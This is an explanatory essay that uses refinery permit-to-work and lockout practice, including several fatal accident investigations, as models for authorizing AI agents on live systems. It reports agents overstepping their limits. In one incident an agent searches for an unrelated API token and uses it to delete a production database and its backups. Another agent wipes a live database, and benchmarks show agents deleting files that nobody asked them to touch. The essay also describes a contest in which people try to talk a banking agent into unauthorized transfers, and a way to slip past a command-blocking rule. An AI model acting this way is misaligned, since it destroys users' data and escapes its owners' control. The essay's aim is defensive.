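# Permit-to-work and lockout as models for authorizing AI agents on live systems

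## What permits, lockout and agent tool calls are

A permit-to-work system is a formal, recorded process for authorizing hazardous work and stating the precautions it needs. Refineries, chemical plants, factories and power companies use one for jobs where ordinary instructions are not enough, such as welding, entering a vessel, cutting into pipework that carries something dangerous, or repairing a machine that someone could start by mistake. The permit itself is a document that allows named people to do a stated job at a stated place and time. Many of the same sites also use lockout, in which the worker who could get hurt padlocks the switch or valve that keeps the equipment off, and holds on to the key.

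Permit-to-work and lockout were developed for physical plant. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, now work on databases, cloud accounts and instruments while people are depending on those systems. Like a plant manager, the owner of such a database must decide who may let the work start and what will stop it from going further than intended.

### The life of a permit

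The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), which engineers usually call HSG250, is written for the petroleum and chemical industries, but HSE recommends it wherever permits are used. Job titles vary from site to site, and the guidance is partly meant to give people who move between sites a common vocabulary. The issuing authority checks the precautions and then issues the permit. The performing authority accepts it on behalf of the people doing the work. The area authority controls the place where the work happens, and so knows what else is running there. The guidance also defines an originator, who requests the job, and an isolating authority, who is responsible for making the equipment safe to work on.

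Suppose the shaft seal on a pump in a chemical plant has begun to leak. A maintenance planner requests a permit, saying which pump, what work and roughly how long it will take. Somebody who knows the plant then does a risk assessment to work out what could injure the fitters: the pump moves a corrosive liquid, an operator in the control room can start its motor, and liquid stays in the casing after the motor stops. According to HSE's short introduction to permits, a permit does not replace the risk assessment, though it can be used to tell the fitters the results.

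The assessment determines how the equipment will be isolated, which means separating it from every source of energy or hazardous material. Operators close the valves on either side of the pump, drain the casing and disconnect the motor from its supply. The issuing authority then checks that the precautions on the form are in place on the plant, and only then issues the permit. The area authority agrees that the job can go ahead alongside other activity nearby. The performing authority accepts the permit, and the fitters also sign it to show that they understand the risks and precautions.

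The permit covers only the work it describes. If the fitters find that the motor coupling has cracked too, a permit for a seal does not cover it, and they have to go back and ask. If the shift ends with the pump in pieces, they must make it safe and leave clear instructions for the next crew. A failure at this step contributed to the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. At hand-back, the last stage, someone checks the finished work, the isolations come off, and the operators return the pump to service.

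HSE also describes permits as a means of communication between managers, supervisors, operators and the people doing the job, and advises sites to display them where staff can see which equipment is under repair. It warns that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". A valve recorded as closed on the form may be open. A permit works only if people read it, compare it with the plant and stop at its limits.

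### What lockout adds

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its lockout rule in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The notice describes a worker who was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a colleague dusting in the control room knocked a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the worker's head and killed him. Lockout guards against this by locking the machine's energy sources off while the protected worker keeps the key. Tagout is weaker because it relies on a warning tag, which doesn't physically stop anyone from turning the energy back on. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, was published on September 1, 1989 and took effect on January 2, 1990, according to OSHA's instructions to its inspectors, *29 CFR 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (1990). It covers servicing and maintenance in general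 industry, with exceptions that include construction, farming and power utilities' own installations. The text of the rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), requires a lock wherever the equipment can take one, unless the employer can demonstrate that tags protect workers fully. It also sets a fixed sequence of steps, from preparing for shutdown to verifying that the machine is de-energized.

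The lock enforces the isolation even when someone hasn't read the permit. If an operator tried to start the leaking pump's motor, the padlock on the isolating switch would stop him. But the padlock doesn't show whether replacing the seal was a good idea, or whether the fitters may also open the pump next door. Someone has to decide those things and write them in the permit, which authorizes the work.

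US law treats permits and lockout as separate things. OSHA's *Work Authorization Permits* explains that the lockout rule does not require a permit, but that an employer may use one to meet the requirements for group lockout, where a crew works under shared protection. The permit must then identify the equipment, the kinds of energy in it, the methods for safe work and the procedure for the task. In group lockout, the key to the equipment's locks usually goes into a box, and each worker hangs a personal padlock on the box. Nobody can reach the key until every worker has finished and removed their padlock.

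The American lockout rule allows work permits because some jobs are too large for a lockbox. Chemical manufacturers told OSHA that a major overhaul could mean locking or tagging a hundred or more isolating devices for a crew of 25 or more, and electric utilities described jobs that ran over several shifts under a work permit. OSHA accepted the utilities' method provided that the locks or tags stay on the equipment for the whole job, each worker signs on and off the permit, and incoming workers walk the equipment to check that it is still de-energized before they start. The signature replaces each worker's own padlock, but each worker can still see the isolation in person, which OSHA called perhaps the most critical element of continuous protection.

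### An agent at work on a live system

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments. The model only generates the request. Ordinary software around it runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call.

Suppose some orders at an online shop have been appearing twice, and an engineer asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent's first tool call names a function that queries the order database, with an argument specifying every pair of orders that share a customer, an item and a time. The surrounding software passes the query to the database with a credential, which is a token, key or password that a system accepts as proof of authority. The database returns the matching rows, and the agent's next tool call is to delete 312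 of them. The database is a live system, meaning one in use, where a change affects real users, data or equipment at once. If forty of those rows were orders from customers who really did want two of something, those orders are gone before anyone looks at the agent's work. The credential was valid for both calls, and would also have been valid for deleting the whole table.

That story involves several kinds of permission, and it helps to have separate words for them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, defines a grant as part of the user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. Here the grant is the engineer's loosely worded instruction to remove duplicate orders. An approval is an explicit yes from a person or designated reviewer to one action or a wider grant, such as a yes to deleting those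 312 rows. An enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call. Having a delete function among its tools means the agent can call it, but doesn't establish what the engineer has allowed.

The grant is the nearest thing an agent has to a permit, and the enforcement point is the nearest thing to a lock, but neither match is close. A permit describes the work before it begins. With an agent, as Zhou and Zhang point out, the user typically states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it gathers information, so nobody may know when the grant is made that the work will include a deletion. A padlock on a pump also protects the worker from the machine, whereas an enforcement point protects the live system and the people who rely on it from the agent.

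### How people authorize agents in 2026

Coding agents show the usual arrangement most clearly because their makers document it in detail. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the program stop for a person's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code is an enforcement point in the full sense because it enforces these rules itself, and instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

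A rule that blocks typed commands is weaker than a padlock because it matches only the text of the command. A rule that refuses anything beginning "git push", the usual way to send code to a shared server, does not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. For firmer limits, it points users to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network a command can reach however the command is worded. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* puts the sandbox first for its own coding agent, Codex. On a user's machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which by default confines changes to the working folder and turns network access off. A separate approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask.

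Over the year, the job of approving agents' actions has partly moved from users to a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many were approving by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, with deny rules still in force. Codex offers a comparable reviewer, but OpenAI sends approval requests to the user by default. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

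Some agents run unattended, for instance in scheduled jobs. Recent versions of Claude Code start such runs in the mode that requires approvals, and refuse any call that needs approval unless an allow rule or the developer's own code provides it. A person who writes an allow rule is authorizing an action in advance, possibly weeks before the agent makes the call.

When a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves an allow rule that applies to every future session in that code repository. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice is close to allowing any command. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, and they apply again when the user leaves it.

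Credentials last in much the same way. A database password or an access key ordinarily works until somebody changes or revokes it, so the agent that removed duplicate orders on Monday can log in on Thursday for another task with the same access. Zhou and Zhang observe that a valid credential does not establish that an action is still authorized. Another agent may have used up the limit on the task, an earlier attempt may already have succeeded, or the user may have withdrawn the grant. There are exceptions. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while it sets up a task and removes them before the agent begins, and researchers have built systems that tie a credential to one session or one operation. But a saved rule together with a standing password is closer to a site pass than to a permit, because it lets the holder in day after day without specifying which pump they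 may work on.

A permit system depends on the people who use it. A fitter who signs a permit to work on a pump can walk over and check the valves, may lose a hand if one is open, and will still have to answer for the signature next week. An agent can generate the same acknowledgment in a second without checking anything, risking injury or being held accountable later. So there are three things to ask before copying any of the plant's mechanisms, from the signature to the padlock: what it does, what it relies on, and whether an agent supplies that.

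## How a permit states the job, the equipment and the stopping points

A permit can limit a job only if it identifies exactly that job. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, written for people who assess major-hazard sites, warns of permits that are the wrong type or contain wrong information about the work, and of crews that don't keep to the terms. HSE expects a permit to describe the type of work and the precautions, and expects the operators to know how long the job is likely to take. Guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, adds the exact location, the hazards and the people authorized to do the work. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) cites that guidance in *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

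On a permit for the leaking pump, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the form has it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Replace the shaft seal | Keeps the fitters from going on to other repairs that nobody has assessed |
| Exact location | The pump's number and position | Plants are full of identical equipment |
| Duration | Start and finish times | Operators need to know when they will be without the pump, and a check made in the morning may not hold by evening |
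| Hazards | Corrosive liquid in the casing; a motor that someone can start remotely | Fitters need to know what could injure them, and the issuing authority needs to know which type of permit to use |
| Precautions | Valves closed, casing drained, motor disconnected, face shields worn | Gives the issuing authority something to check on the plant before signing |
| People | Issuing authority, performing authority and fitters | Settles who may do the work and who answers for it |

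These entries describe one piece of equipment at one time. If the fitters go to the pump next door by mistake, the permit may not protect them even if every entry is correct.

### The release at PEMEX Deer Park

On October 10, 2024, a maintenance crew made that kind of mistake at a refinery in Deer Park, Texas, owned by PEMEX, Mexico's state oil company. The refinery's Amine Unit recovers hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost immediately at concentrations above 1,000 parts per million. The unit has two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7, which share the same platforms. ARU6 was down for maintenance and ARU7 was running. The neighboring Sulfur Unit was in a turnaround, a planned shutdown, and operators had emptied and isolated everything inside its boundary.

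Two nights earlier, a crew from the contractor Repcon had installed 15 blinds in ARU6. A blind is a plate that closes off a pipe at a flange, the bolted joint between two lengths of pipe. Operators hung orange-and-blue tags directly on 14 of them. They couldn't easily reach the last one, Blind 407, so they hung its tag on a railing on the platform above. The crew also put red flange-locking devices over the bolts, as they had been doing in the Sulfur Unit. The procedure for the Amine Unit didn't call for these devices, and the operator didn't know they were there.

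By the morning of October 10, the maintenance was finished, and at 8:18 a.m. an operator issued Repcon's day crew a single permit to remove all 15 blinds. None of the crew's four boilermakers had worked in the Amine Unit before. For the first 13 blinds, the permit required masks that filter the air. The last two were in pipes that normally carry acid gas, which is about 90% hydrogen sulfide, and some of that gas might leak back from connected pipework. For those two, the permit required masks fed with clean air through a hose. It also included the words "Ops present for each break". A break is the moment when a crew opens pipework to the air.

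The operator led the foreman and the boilermakers around the unit with a list and a sketch, but only the foreman walked to all 15 locations. At the first 13, the operator opened drain valves, checked pressure gauges and tested the air to show that the pipes were empty. He left the last two for later because he expected to be there when the crew opened those pipes. He watched the crew complete 12 blinds, then left for other duties. The foreman carried on because he believed he had verbal permission.

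The crew finished the thirteenth blind at about 3 p.m. The operator's shift ended at about 3:30, and he left the refinery after briefing his replacement. Two of the boilermakers climbed to Blind 407, about 25 feet up, while the other two went to a blind elsewhere in the unit. The pair at Blind 407 had no operator with them. They connected their air hoses and took off their personal gas detectors, which refinery policy allowed for anyone on supplied air.

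The boilermakers faced two identical pipes, five feet apart. The ARU6 pipe was empty, but the ARU7 pipe held acid gas at about 15 pounds per square inch. They didn't see the tag on the railing above them, but they saw a flange-locking device on the ARU7 flange and began to unbolt it.

At 4:22 p.m., portable monitors about 100 feet away in the Sulfur Unit detected hydrogen sulfide. The two boilermakers were breathing clean air and did not have their detectors with them, so they could not smell the leak or hear a detector alarm. A minute later the flange burst open. One boilermaker escaped down a ladder, and the other collapsed near the top of it and died. The wind carried the gas into the Sulfur Unit, where a worker for another contractor, about 250 feet from the flange, lost consciousness while climbing down a ladder and also died. Emergency crews took almost an hour to bolt the flange back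 together, by which time about 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide had escaped. Thirteen more contract workers went to medical facilities, and officials in two neighboring cities told residents to shelter indoors.

### One permit for 15 blinds

PEMEX's procedure allowed several jobs to share a permit only if the isolation, hazards and safeguards were the same for all of them. These plainly differed here, since the permit specified different masks for different blinds. The CSB concludes that a separate permit for the acid gas blinds would have prompted another joint visit to the site, and that an operator would then probably have been there to identify the right flange. This seems likely, because when the boilermakers began to unbolt the flange, their permit was eight hours old and the operator who had visited the site with them had gone home.

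But a narrow permit isn't enough if the crew starts work long after the walkthrough. On February 1, 2025, contractors at PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, were to install one blind at one flange. CSB's *Incident Reports Volume 4* (2026) describes what happened, drawing on PBF's own investigation. During the walkthrough, someone had pointed out the flange with a laser pointer because it was on a scaffold. A yellow tag hung nearby, but the contractors had no training in the refinery's tagging system. An operator issued the permit at 11:30 a.m. Almost two hours later, two workers began unbolting a different flange, connected to a running process. Hydrocarbons hotter than 600 degrees Fahrenheit escaped and caught fire. The workers jumped from the scaffold and got away, but the fire burned for three days and caused an estimated $924 million in damage.

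PBF's rules required an operator to be present for a "first break", the first opening of a system, and the permit used that term. After a miscommunication, no operator was there. The workers' supervisor returned while they were unbolting the flange, but he couldn't see which flange it was from where he stood.

When a job needs an operator present, PBF operators now issue a separate permit for each blind, and only once the workers are at the site and ready to start. The timing probably matters more than the number of permits, because the operator, the crew and the flange are all in the same place when the crew gets permission to work.

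### A hold point that people read differently

A hold point is a step where work must stop until a named person has checked something. The instruction "Ops present for each break" should have created one at Deer Park. The operator told the CSB he had also asked the foreman to alert an operator before opening the acid gas pipes. The foreman understood that an operator had to be there only for the first break of the morning. The boilermakers thought the permit let them remove all 15 blinds.

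On a plain reading, the word "each" supports the operator's interpretation. But he had left after 12 blinds, and the crew had finished the thirteenth without him, which may have made the foreman's interpretation look right. The CSB disagrees with both and takes the line to mean that an operator should have been present when the crew first opened the pipework for the 13 blinds, and again when it opened the acid gas pipes.

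CCPS guidance recommends that hold points be unambiguous and make clear who is responsible for them. The line on the permit doesn't specify a blind, who should call the operator, or what the operator should check on arrival. A firmer version might have prohibited the crew from loosening any bolt on either acid gas blind until the foreman had called the unit operator and the operator had identified the flange and shown that the pipe was empty.

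Even a stopping point written on the permit would have relied on the crew remembering to stop. They had been removing blinds for hours, and their only reminder to stop at Blind 407 would have been a line on a form they had received that morning. A second permit is stronger because the crew has no authority to begin the work it covers until someone issues it. The CSB similarly observes that two permits would have worked much like an unambiguous hold point.

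### Marking the right equipment

Nothing the boilermakers had been given or could see established which flange to open. The sketch showed Blind 407 on a pipe that wasn't connected to anything, beside another blind that was actually several yards away. The tag was out of sight. The right flange was marked with an X inside a circle, which contractors used during turnarounds to mark equipment for opening. But the night crew had drawn it while installing the blind, and no rule required anyone to erase such marks afterward, so the boilermakers couldn't tell whether it was for this job or the last one. The refinery's policy required labels on its pipes, but neither of these two pipes had one.

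The blind on the ARU7 pipe was in the open position, which was also a sign that the pipe was live. The surviving boilermaker later identified the positions of blinds correctly from photographs, but he wasn't looking for them on the day. He and his colleagues believed they were still in the turnaround, when every pipe was empty. PEMEX had explained the Amine Unit's status to the foreman and relied on him to pass it on, but the information never reached the boilermakers. The locked valve isolated the ARU6 pipe throughout, but nobody was opening that pipe.

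PEMEX already had a better method for cutting pipes. An operator and a coordinator tell the crew where to cut, and the people who will do the cutting put orange tape on the pipe where they think the cut should go. The operator can then spot a misunderstanding before work starts. Both sides sign and date the tape before the crew gets its permit. This procedure didn't cover opening flanges. At PBF, people pointed out the flange to the crew, but at least some of the crew thought they meant a different one. The CSB quotes Trevor Kletz, a well-known writer on process safety, who had warned that it isn't enough to describe equipment, point it out or even show it to the worker.

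Since the accident, PEMEX has required operators to hang the tag on the blind. The equipment's owner and the worker who will open the flange both sign the tag, and anyone who takes over the work must sign it before opening anything. The CSB found no industry standard for such markings apart from the requirements for lockout. It recommended that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers write guidelines, including a way to remove the markings after the job.

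Software systems, like chemical plants, can have parts that are easy to confuse. An agent can delete records from a live database when it was supposed to work on a test copy with the same tables.

On May 20, 2025, two contractors at Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, were to replace a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts to relieve excess pressure. The permit and planning documents correctly identified the disc as RD-217N, but Olin's operators had isolated, emptied and tagged the nearly identical pipework around another disc, RD-217S. The contractors went to the disc on their permit and began to take apart its holder, which was still connected to liquid chlorine at 100 pounds per square inch. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. An emergency responder was seriously injured when he inhaled chlorine after his air supply ran out.

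The operator and the contractors hadn't walked to the job together, and the contractors hadn't reviewed or signed the isolation plan or the tag. The CSB judges that trying to take these steps should have revealed the error, because they would have found the tag on the wrong disc. So a crew that follows a correct permit exactly can still open a live pipe. Someone has to check at the equipment that the number on the permit, the tag and the isolation all belong to the same piece of equipment.

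### The evidence from surgery

The CSB supports its case for standard markings with the example of hospitals, where surgeons mark the patient's skin to avoid operating in the wrong place. *Reducing the Risks of Wrong-Site Surgery* (2014), by the Health Research & Educational Trust and the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, reports on eight American hospitals and surgery centers that looked for weaknesses in their procedures and tried to fix them. The number of cases with identifiable risks fell by 46% in scheduling, 63% in the area where patients wait before surgery and 51% in the operating room.

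These percentages measure cases in which something happened that could lead to a wrong-site operation, such as a missing consent form, a mark in the wrong kind of ink or a rushed check before the incision. Wrong-site operations themselves are so rare that a hospital might have to monitor them for years to see a change. The middle figure reflects a fall from 52% to 19% in the share of cases with a defect before surgery, according to *Joint Commission, providers address wrong-site surgeries* in the trade publication Health Imaging. Other organizations that adopted the method later had reductions of 45%, 30% and 55%. The result was weakest in the waiting area, where staff mark the site.

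The hospitals also made many changes at once. Some stopped accepting phone bookings that had no written documents to support them, and one switched to permanent markers after finding that a skin preparation washed the marks off. The totals don't show how much of the improvement came from marking, so the CSB's conclusion that marking standards have reduced misidentification in medicine goes further than the study does. The CSB's other example is 811, the number Americans call to have buried pipes and cables marked before they dig. The CSB cites a government figure that callers have a 99% chance of avoiding an incident, but gives no rate for people who dig without calling.

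The surgical study is more useful as a description of a working hold point. At Rhode Island Hospital, the surgeon calls a time-out before the incision, and everyone in the room stops and follows a script with a part for each person. They check the patient, the site and the procedure against the original documents. When one patient is having several procedures, La Veta Surgical Center in California repeats the time-out between them. Its staff faced much the same problem as a crew with 15 blinds on one permit.

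### Work next door and work without a permit

The second person who died at Deer Park wasn't on the permit. He was doing a different job in the Sulfur Unit and wore no respirator because the equipment around him was empty. At least 10 contracting companies had people in that unit. The refinery's maintenance procedure for the Amine Unit warned that hydrogen sulfide from a large leak could drift into neighboring units. Its permit procedure required staff to assess such risks on a separate form for simultaneous operations.

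The box on Repcon's permit was checked to show that someone had reviewed and managed conflicting work, but nobody had filled in the assessment form. The form gave no guidance on how to do the assessment. One operator told the CSB that the box "probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it", which was one of several gaps between procedure and practice at the refinery. A proper review might have led PEMEX to postpone the work until after the turnaround, or to do it when fewer people were downwind.

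At the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, the most dangerous task had no permit. HSE's *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994) describes how, on September 21, 1992, staff set out to clean a distillation tank that nobody had opened for cleaning in 30 years. The tank held a layer of sludge about 34 centimeters deep, rich in compounds that become unstable when hot. The area manager ordered steam heating to soften the sludge and advised that the temperature shouldn't exceed 90°C. But the thermometer was above the sludge and measured only the air inside the tank.

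At 10:15 a.m. a team leader wrote a permit for a fitter to remove the lid from an opening in the side of the tank. The fitter signed on and went to lunch, so some operators volunteered to remove the lid, and the team leader wrote them a second permit. The area manager assumed the sludge inside was a stable tar. Nobody analyzed the sludge or tested the air in the tank, and the operators began raking it out with a metal rake. When the fitter returned, someone realized that the pipe feeding the tank was still open, and the fitter received a third permit, to seal it. He was working on the pipe at about 1:20 p.m. when a jet of flame shot out of the opening. The jet cut through a control building and struck the main office block, 55 meters away, and five people died.

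None of the three permits mentioned the raking. Taking off a lid and sealing a pipe are ordinary jobs for a fitter, and it was probably easy to see that they needed permits. The plant's own operators improvised the raking with a tool they had found on the ground. But the heating and cleaning, more than the work on the lid or the pipe, called for someone to ask what was in the tank.

HSE concluded that a thorough hazard assessment could have prevented the accident. A permit for the raking would have had a space for hazards, but whoever filled it in would still have had to identify the right ones. The team leader who wrote the other permits had returned to that plant two weeks earlier, after 10 years away, and the area manager would presumably have told him that the sludge was tar. The factory had formal procedures for cleaning other stills, and senior managers knew that such residues could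 explode, but nobody referred the job to those managers.

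## Limiting an agent's grant to one task and one target

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single call to Railway, the firm that hosts it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, the separate environment developers use for testing.

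In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars.

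Railway later recovered all the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that the company offered no way to limit a token. He says Crane's token was the widest kind, with access to the whole account, and that Railway also had tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment would probably have kept the agent out of production. But these tokens don't limit which operations the holder can perform, so Crane apparently couldn't have made one that only managed domains.

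Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API deleted immediately. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explains this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13. Since the PocketOS case, the API has had the same 48-hour delay.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules in its instructions. The reply is weaker evidence than the rest of his account. Crane knows what he asked for, and Railway confirms the call and the token. But a language model asked to explain an earlier action composes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and nothing in this answer establishes that a guess about staging led to the call. One of the rules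 it quotes is about destructive git commands, which don't include deleting a volume.

### A live database in the wrong argument

Three months later, another agent wiped a production database, this time with access the owner had deliberately given it. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database behind a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to July 28 and traces it to one command, "prisma migrate diff".

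Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and this command compares two versions of a database's structure. It may need a shadow database, a disposable one in which Prisma replays all past changes. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database. Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt.

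The command reset all 22 tables. The lost data included user accounts, reviews and almost 130 records about software tools, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A token limited to the right project would have let this command through, because the developer wanted the agent to change that database. A rule based only on the command's name would also have allowed it, since "diff" suggests that nothing will change. As at Deer Park, the work was authorized but was done on the wrong target.

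### Checking a call before it runs

To catch both of these calls, an enforcement point has to check more than the credential. The table shows what it would compare, assuming the first agent's grant covered a task in staging and the second's covered repairs to the structure of one database.

| Check | What the software compares | PocketOS | Opus 5 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent and its task with the holder of the grant | A staging agent, using a token made for domains: refuse | The developer's agent: pass |
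| Tool | The requested operation with the permitted ones | Delete a volume: refuse | Compare two structures: pass |
| Arguments | Each value with its limits | A volume outside staging: refuse | A shadow address not on a list of disposable databases: refuse |
| Target | The object the call will actually reach with the one in the grant | The production volume: refuse | The right database, but in a role that empties it: refuse |
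| Conditions | Time, running totals and any approval the call needs | No approval for a deletion: refuse | No approval for a reset: refuse |
| Verdict | The results above | Refuse | Refuse |

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a working system of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and its limits, such as a maximum payment. A separate policy pack holds the rules for one type of action, for instance refunds. The check is a function:

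authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P the passport, Π the policy pack, D the decision and L a signed log entry. The function refuses the call if the passport isn't active, if the passport doesn't list the capability, or if no policy pack covers it. It then checks whether the agent's assurance level, which grades how thoroughly somebody has verified who is behind the agent, meets the pack's minimum. Next it tests the call's arguments against each rule, so a refund above the limit fails. If the passport requires approval, the function is supposed to pass the call to a person, though the reference software doesn't do this yet. A call that passes all these steps can run.

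The decision doesn't involve a language model, so the same inputs always produce the same result. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. But it works only if the software around the agent runs it before every call and can identify what the call does. The PocketOS agent contacted Railway from a command line, so a check on tool names would have found only a shell command, not a tool called "delete volume".

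The service that receives a request can better check it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a credential that lists the permitted actions and resources. The service checks each request against this list before acting on it. One version also ties the credential to a private key, so a thief with only the token can't use it. If Railway had worked this way, the domain token couldn't have been used to delete anything.

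Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, the rules permitted almost any transfer, and participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. The model never requested a transfer in about a quarter of those attempts, and the policy check refused only five. At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

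The zero success rate at the hardest level is less impressive than it sounds, because the passport there had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the check would have refused a legitimate transfer too. (Elsewhere Uchibeke describes this level as permitting transfers to listed recipients, which seems inconsistent with a $0 limit.) The contest does show that the check can refuse a transfer even after someone has persuaded the model to make it. But a useful grant has to allow some transfers, and Uchibeke gives no success rates for the three intermediate levels, which might have shown how well such a grant resists manipulation. He also founded the company that develops and runs the system.

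### Limits that get lost on the way

Zhou and Zhang's survey, published in November 2026, describes four kinds of control. One kind checks an agent's tool calls. The others write policies or derive them from a task, establish whom the agent acts for and how much authority it receives, and follow data after the agent has read it. A central finding is that a user's restriction can be lost between these controls even when each one works correctly.

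In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this properly, but the credential made from it simply permits sending mail. The mail service sees only the credential, so it would send any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang write the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice. E is everything those credentials and rules allow to happen, α translates this into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. So nothing that the controls let through may fall outside the policy. Crane's token fails this test badly. He intended it for managing domains, and it allowed the holder to delete volumes.

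Some systems in the survey deal with the target directly. One identifies the object a call will reach before deciding whether to allow it, then checks at the moment of use that the call reaches that object. Checking only the name would miss a change in which object the name refers to between the decision and the use.

### How often agents exceed a harmless request

Tests suggest that agents overstep fairly often even when nobody is attacking them, so PocketOS may not have been a freak accident. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 harmless tasks, each of which an agent could finish without exceeding the request. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, and one holds the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords.

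Qu and colleagues counted an action as overeager if the request hadn't authorized it, even implicitly, and it changed something or read something sensitive. Over about 7,500 runs, the average across products and models was 10.8%. These are the rates for the three models they ran in all four products:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
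| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had by far the lowest rates and also finished slightly more of its tasks than the others, so asking doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had marked as overeager were fine. All of these scoring errors were in one type of scenario.

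Stating the limits in the prompt helps, though it isn't clear how much. In a pilot with 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the full set of tasks, where the files and wording also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

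A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks. We would expect a higher rate from this benchmark because it searches for scenarios that bring the behavior out. Agents also tend to pick stronger tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time.

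### A permit for the orders table

Suppose the online shop wants each order to show a delivery region, so that the warehouse can sort its parcels. An engineer asks an agent to add a column to the production "orders" table and fill it in for 180,000 existing orders, using the postcode. A permit for the first part of the job could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Add the column "delivery_region" to "orders" and fill it in for 500 trial orders |
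| Holder | Agent run 7f3c, started by the engineer L. Brandt; no other run and no sub-agent |
| Issuer | R. Okafor, owner of the orders database |
| Target | Database 9e41c7, table 16482: permanent numbers that the host and the database assigned when they created them |
| Allowed operations | Read order numbers and postcodes; add one column; write to that column |
| Argument limits | The new column holds text and starts empty. Writes affect only the 500 order numbers on the attached list, at most 100 per call, and only where the region is still empty. Values must come from a list of 12 region codes |
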